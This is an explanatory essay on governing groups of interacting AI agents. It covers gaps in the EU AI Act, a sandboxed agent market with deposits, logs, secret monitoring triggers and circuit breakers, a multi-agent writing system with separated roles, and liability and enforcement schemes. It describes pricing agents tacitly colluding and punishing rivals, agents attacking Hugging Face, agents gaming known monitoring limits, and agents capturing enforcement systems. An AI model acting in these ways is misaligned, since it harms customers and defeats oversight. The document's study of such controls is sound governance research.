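The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law so far. Most of its rules and enforcement powers start to apply on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act focuses on evaluating each model, attacking it to find weaknesses, and reducing the "systemic risks" it poses. Social Europe compares this to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators examined each bank but not the financial system.

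The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of a very powerful model. In finance, the term means a risk that stems from how the parts of a system are connected, which is closer to what happens when agents interact. The Act also sets rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, which include hiring but not setting retail prices. A system that screens job applicants could meet these rules and still reject the same people as nine other systems.

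Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. Its measure of accuracy depends on a task having a correct answer, which many agents' tasks don't have. Its approach to robustness focuses on technical backups and can miss failures that appear only after an agent has interacted with the outside world for a long time. Companies that provide models must address misuse, but companies that build agents from those models have only general cybersecurity duties.

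Guidance on who is responsible also covers only one company at a time. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers of general-purpose models should divide up four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. A developer could assign all four and still have no one responsible for what its model does when it interacts with other companies' models.

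Rules about single models can still catch some group failures. Nearly all the agents in the July incident were copies of one model, so a regulator could have required OpenAI to test a thousand copies together. Such a test wouldn't help in the kettle case if the four agents came from four developers, because no developer would have the whole group to test.

### Designing the market

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade in a market that is separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with monitored gates between them. The market would work roughly as follows:

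1. To enter, an agent registers a digital identity that is tied to its legal owner. Agents that it creates are tied to the same owner.
2. Before taking on high-stakes work, it pays a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
3. The market records agents' transactions and decisions in a log that nobody can alter afterwards.
4. Monitoring software searches the log for suspicious patterns, such as supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together. The exact triggers stay secret, because agents would learn to stay just below a known limit.
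5. If activity becomes dangerously fast or unstable, circuit breakers raise fees, slow down particular agents or pause the whole market.
6. If a group's abilities or computing power suddenly jump, the market isolates it and limits its resources.

Agents would also pay for their side effects on other agents. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to fill a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, because this makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate.

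The deposits would have to be large. Each kettle shop gains about €15,000 a month from the high price. If the overseer has a one-in-ten chance of catching the shop in any month, the shop expects to lose a tenth of its deposit that month, so the deposit would have to exceed €150,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. A small shop may not have that much, and a wrong verdict could ruin it.

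The best evidence for circuit breakers comes from existing markets, where a five-second pause stopped the fall in futures prices during the flash crash of 2010. But circuit breakers respond to sudden change, so they are better suited to accidents than to lasting influence. A steady price, such as €46 every day for a kettle, would not trigger one.

The operator of a separate market would be the first party able to see the whole kettle problem. It could repeat Calvano and colleagues' experiment by making one agent cut its price and watching whether the others retaliated. It could then charge the agents a fee or suspend them. But it may not want to, because an operator that takes a 10% commission earns €4.60 on a €46 kettle and €4 on a €40 one. It therefore benefits from the high price unless that price reduces sales by more than about 13%.

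The log could also make things worse by helping pricing software follow competitors, as Germany's public petrol prices do. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict some information to approved overseers. This is sensible, but it leaves customers relying on the overseers.

Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careful agents may lose to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certificates of safety will let careful agents charge more. The kettle shops have a different problem, which is that no shop has a reason to cut its price first. A shop whose agent stopped matching its rivals and charged €40 would gain customers until the others cut their prices too. It would stay in business but lose most of its €15,000 a month.

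### Giving agents institutions

Companies separate duties and hire auditors rather than assume that all their staff are honest and competent. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the same idea to a system of seven agents that writes documents. Three of them do the main work. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, and a draft usually needs 85 to pass.

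The Critic works without sources because a reader who knows that the evidence exists may forgive a draft that explains it badly. Human institutions have similar rules, such as anonymous peer review, but people can break them. Waites gave the Critic no function for opening the source documents, so it can't read them, regardless of its instructions.

The system attempted 474 tasks and completed 327 (69%), at an average cost of 29 cents. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and found unsupported claims in 52%. In the 98 tasks with a full record of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first version and the last.

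The Composer had the impossible task of writing a research survey from a search record containing little except titles, authors and snippets.

| Draft | What the Composer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Corroborator rejected it |
| 2 | Explained the problem and asked for clarification | Corroborator rejected it |
| 3 | Listed the papers without analysing them | Critic scored it 28 |
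| 4 | Refused to invent themes and offered four alternatives | Critic scored it 85 |
| 5 | Developed the refusal into a plan for avoiding the problem | Critic scored it 92 |

Nobody had told the Composer to refuse, and Waites attributes its refusal to feedback from the other two agents. But the Corroborator labelled the honest second draft "fabricated", so the system rejected the right response before rewarding a longer version of it. The agents also had access to theories about institutions, because they were helping to write the paper about themselves. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without that material.

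The figures don't show that separating the roles made the agents more reliable. Waites didn't compare the system with a single agent or with a version in which the Critic could see the sources. The system's own agents gave all the verdicts and scores. Since work normally stops once a draft scores 85, the last score will tend to be higher than the first even if the Critic is erratic. A coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of genuine quality control. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, and a person supervised them throughout. Waites accepts that the results justify controlled experiments but can't replace them.

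Shen and colleagues' news project, in which the 5% limit on misinformation got lost, would be a good place to start. An experimenter could add one agent that sees both the original instructions and the finished code and can reject the code.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* extends the separation of roles to a whole economy. Ruan (2026) objects to agents that plan their own work, carry it out and then judge the result. Ruan proposes that one branch write the terms and limits of each job, another do the work, and a third check the result before releasing it or allowing any irreversible step. Contracts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls, would enforce the division. Ruan illustrates the scheme with a design for settling cross-border financial trades, which shows how the parts would fit together but not how they would perform. Ruan also works for the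 NetX Foundation, and the scheme runs on the NETX token, so the proposal partly promotes a product.

Political institutions other than modern constitutions can also serve as models. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) treats the institutions of different civilisations as a source of designs for groups of agents, because these civilisations all had to settle who proposes, who reviews, who acts and how to correct mistakes.

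Neither Waites's design nor Ruan's would do much about the kettle prices as it stands. In Waites's design, one owner decides what each agent can see, but the four shops have no common owner. Each shop could add an agent to review its prices, but a reviewer working for the shop's profit would approve €46. Ruan's third branch could be independent of the shops, but it would check each job against that job's terms. No shop's terms would mention the price across the market, so somebody would first have to write a rule about the joint outcome.

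In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) think that agents need a "social fabric". Their example is 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten keep fishing and return with a full catch. If nothing happens to the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. People have norms, reputations and laws that make restraint worthwhile, but agents mostly don't. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the alignment of individual models.

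The parable describes unfair competition well, but in the kettle market the boat that breaks ranks corresponds to the shop that cuts its price, which is what customers want. The agents keep the price high by reliably punishing anyone who undercuts it, so in a sense they already have a norm and enforce it. OpenAI's agents also had norms, and they kept attacking Hugging Face. Shared norms among agents protect outsiders only if outsiders have some say in them.

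### Dividing responsibility between companies

The Australian report by Reid and colleagues takes a more administrative approach and maps who can act on each risk. According to the Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents*, as a company's agents deal with more outsiders, the company becomes less able to implement the controls itself, and they come to depend on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action.

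In the kettle case, each shop would probably have to record its agent's instructions and decisions under such a map, and a competition authority would have to combine the records. The authority could then see the pattern, but in most countries legislators would have to ban tacit collusion before it could punish the shops.

The simplest rule would hold every owner responsible for what its agent does. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* suggests similar rules, which would hold people accountable for an agent's purpose and operation. This approach works when one agent does identifiable damage, but less well when each agent's conduct looks innocent on its own.

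Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, under which a firm can be liable even if no employee is. They think a group of agents could have a similar legal status. But unlike a firm, a group of agents that have never exchanged a message has no directors or bank account. The law would have to define the group and provide it with funds, perhaps from the deposits its members paid to enter a market.

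Courts have occasionally divided liability without knowing who caused what. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California heard a case brought by women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to claim from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless that manufacturer could show it hadn't made them. Under the same rule, a shop with 40% of kettle sales would owe €24,000 of the monthly €60,000. The comparison is imperfect because every DES manufacturer had sold a harmful drug, while charging €46 for a kettle is lawful.

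In Garra's simulations, expected damages lowered prices more than a written warning did, which gives some support for making owners pay. A legal duty that covers every shop also removes the disadvantage of going first, at least if it applies to foreign shops that sell to the same customers. But it is hard to prove what the competitive price would have been. A court that guessed €44 would miss two-thirds of the overcharge, and one that guessed €36 would punish shops for prices that competition would have produced.

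Tomašev and colleagues also suggest compulsory insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents. An insurer that covered all four shops might notice the pattern before a regulator did. But it would have a reason to care only if somebody could claim compensation for the high price, so liability would have to be settled first.

### Who would enforce the rules

All these proposals need an enforcer that can see the whole group and interfere with it, which creates the kind of central power that the group lacked. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people or a capable group of agents could capture the enforcement system, then disable it or use it as a weapon. In the kettle market, an operator that sees every shop's private data and can punish any price move already has everything it needs to run a cartel. Tenants accuse RealPage of something similar.

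Baronchelli thinks a single ruler is unlikely. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in existing markets. A platform could keep the records of kettle sales, a competition authority could decide when to investigate, and a court could set the penalty, so none of them could run the market alone. Dividing powers this way causes delay, and if each institution assumes that another is handling a case, the problem of many hands recurs among the regulators. Baronchelli's practical test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach somebody with the authority to put it right, which a customer who overpays for a kettle currently can't do.

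Enforcers also need staff. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At one minute per item, the entire unit would need about four working days to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged, and the transcripts, which are much longer, would take more time. A regulator would therefore have to rely on AI for much of the reading, as Wijk and colleagues did, and could miss the AI's mistakes, as they did.

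Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. Nobody has tried a complete version of any of these schemes on a large population of agents with rival owners. Researchers could test parts of them cheaply in simulated markets with language-model sellers, adding a shared log, a deposit or a market-share penalty one at a time and measuring the effect on price. They could then let some sellers leave for a market without rules to see whether the sellers that stayed lost business.
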